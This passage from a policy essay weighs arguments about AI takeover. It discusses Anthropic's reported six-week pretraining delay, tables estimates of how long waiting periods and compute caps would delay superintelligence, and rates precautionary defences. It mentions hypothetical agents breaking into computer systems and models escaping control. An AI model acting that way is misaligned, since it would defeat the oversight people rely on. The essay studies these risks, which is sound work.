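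Some of Grba's other criticisms don't apply to the takeover argument. He sees no reason to believe that software with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose, but the argument requires only that control would be useful for other purposes. He also thinks the lack of a precise definition of intelligence makes most speculation about AI illegitimate in policymaking, but a regulator doesn't need such a definition to respond to agents that break into computer systems.

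Grba's and O'Sullivan's remaining points count mainly against prioritising AI takeover and basing policy on it. They are a weaker objection to studying it, and a good reason for people with no stake in AI companies to do more of the research. Grba asks for broad, democratic scrutiny that is sceptical but open to potential breakthroughs.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei's essay lists losing control of a model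 among several dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the delay is only partly a case of acting on takeover reasoning.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees also moved from advancing capabilities to alignment and related projects.

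The modelled benefit is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the six-week delay. Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of its length, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) models how much such waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). The table compares its figures with Lifland's and with Larsen and Dean's estimate for a limit on computing power.

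| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
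| 15% cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research | 1 year to the intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

These estimates are not independent. Lifland, Larsen and Dean all published theirs through the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gould and Bostock used the group's model. The estimates also measure only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop someone from stealing the model, or to correct a fault in its training, the benefit could be much larger than two or three days suggests. Judging that would require evidence about how much safer the January model is.

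The delay is easy to defend as a precaution. It addresses specified dangers, it ends automatically, and better security would be useful even if no AI system ever tried to take control. Its main drawback is that a less careful competitor might gain six weeks. The delay also qualifies the conclusion Swoboda and colleagues drew from the failed pause of 2023, since a leading company has now held back voluntarily, though for a much shorter time and without stopping its other research.

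The critics' question about interests also applies to Anthropic's delay. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that the company had gone public on 19 November after raising $81 billion, the largest public offering on record. A newly listed company has reason to look responsible, but its shareholders may dislike a delay. Anthropic's motives are therefore hard to infer, but the delay can be sensible whatever they were.

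The case does little to justify stronger policies. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's earlier remark that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but none of the waits in the table would provide that much time. Larsen and Dean think that even the year gained from their cap would most likely not be enough to prevent a takeover, and they want governments to use it to prepare something more durable. A policy on that scale would be far more expensive, and its supporters need better evidence that misbehaving agents could lead to lasting control.

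### Conditions and consequences

The table applies each defence to takeover on the evidence available in early December 2026.

| Defence | Condition | Does takeover meet it? | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value clarification | The imagined case separates values that usually go together | Yes, whatever the odds | People can use it as a thought experiment, but not as a forecast |
| Roache's argument, for study | High stakes, a probability that isn't negligible, and something to learn | Yes | Researchers have good reason to study it |
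| Roache's argument, for priority | The work achieves more than the same effort elsewhere | Plausibly for some testing and monitoring, unclear for much else | Funders should compare particular projects |
| Precaution | A mechanism, no equally good counter-argument, and a proportionate remedy | Yes for monitoring and short delays, disputed for a worldwide halt | Governments and companies can justify cheap, reversible measures now |
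| Early design | People can do something useful before the harm appears | Yes, while developers are still choosing how to train and monitor agents | Developers should favour safeguards that would help even without a takeover |
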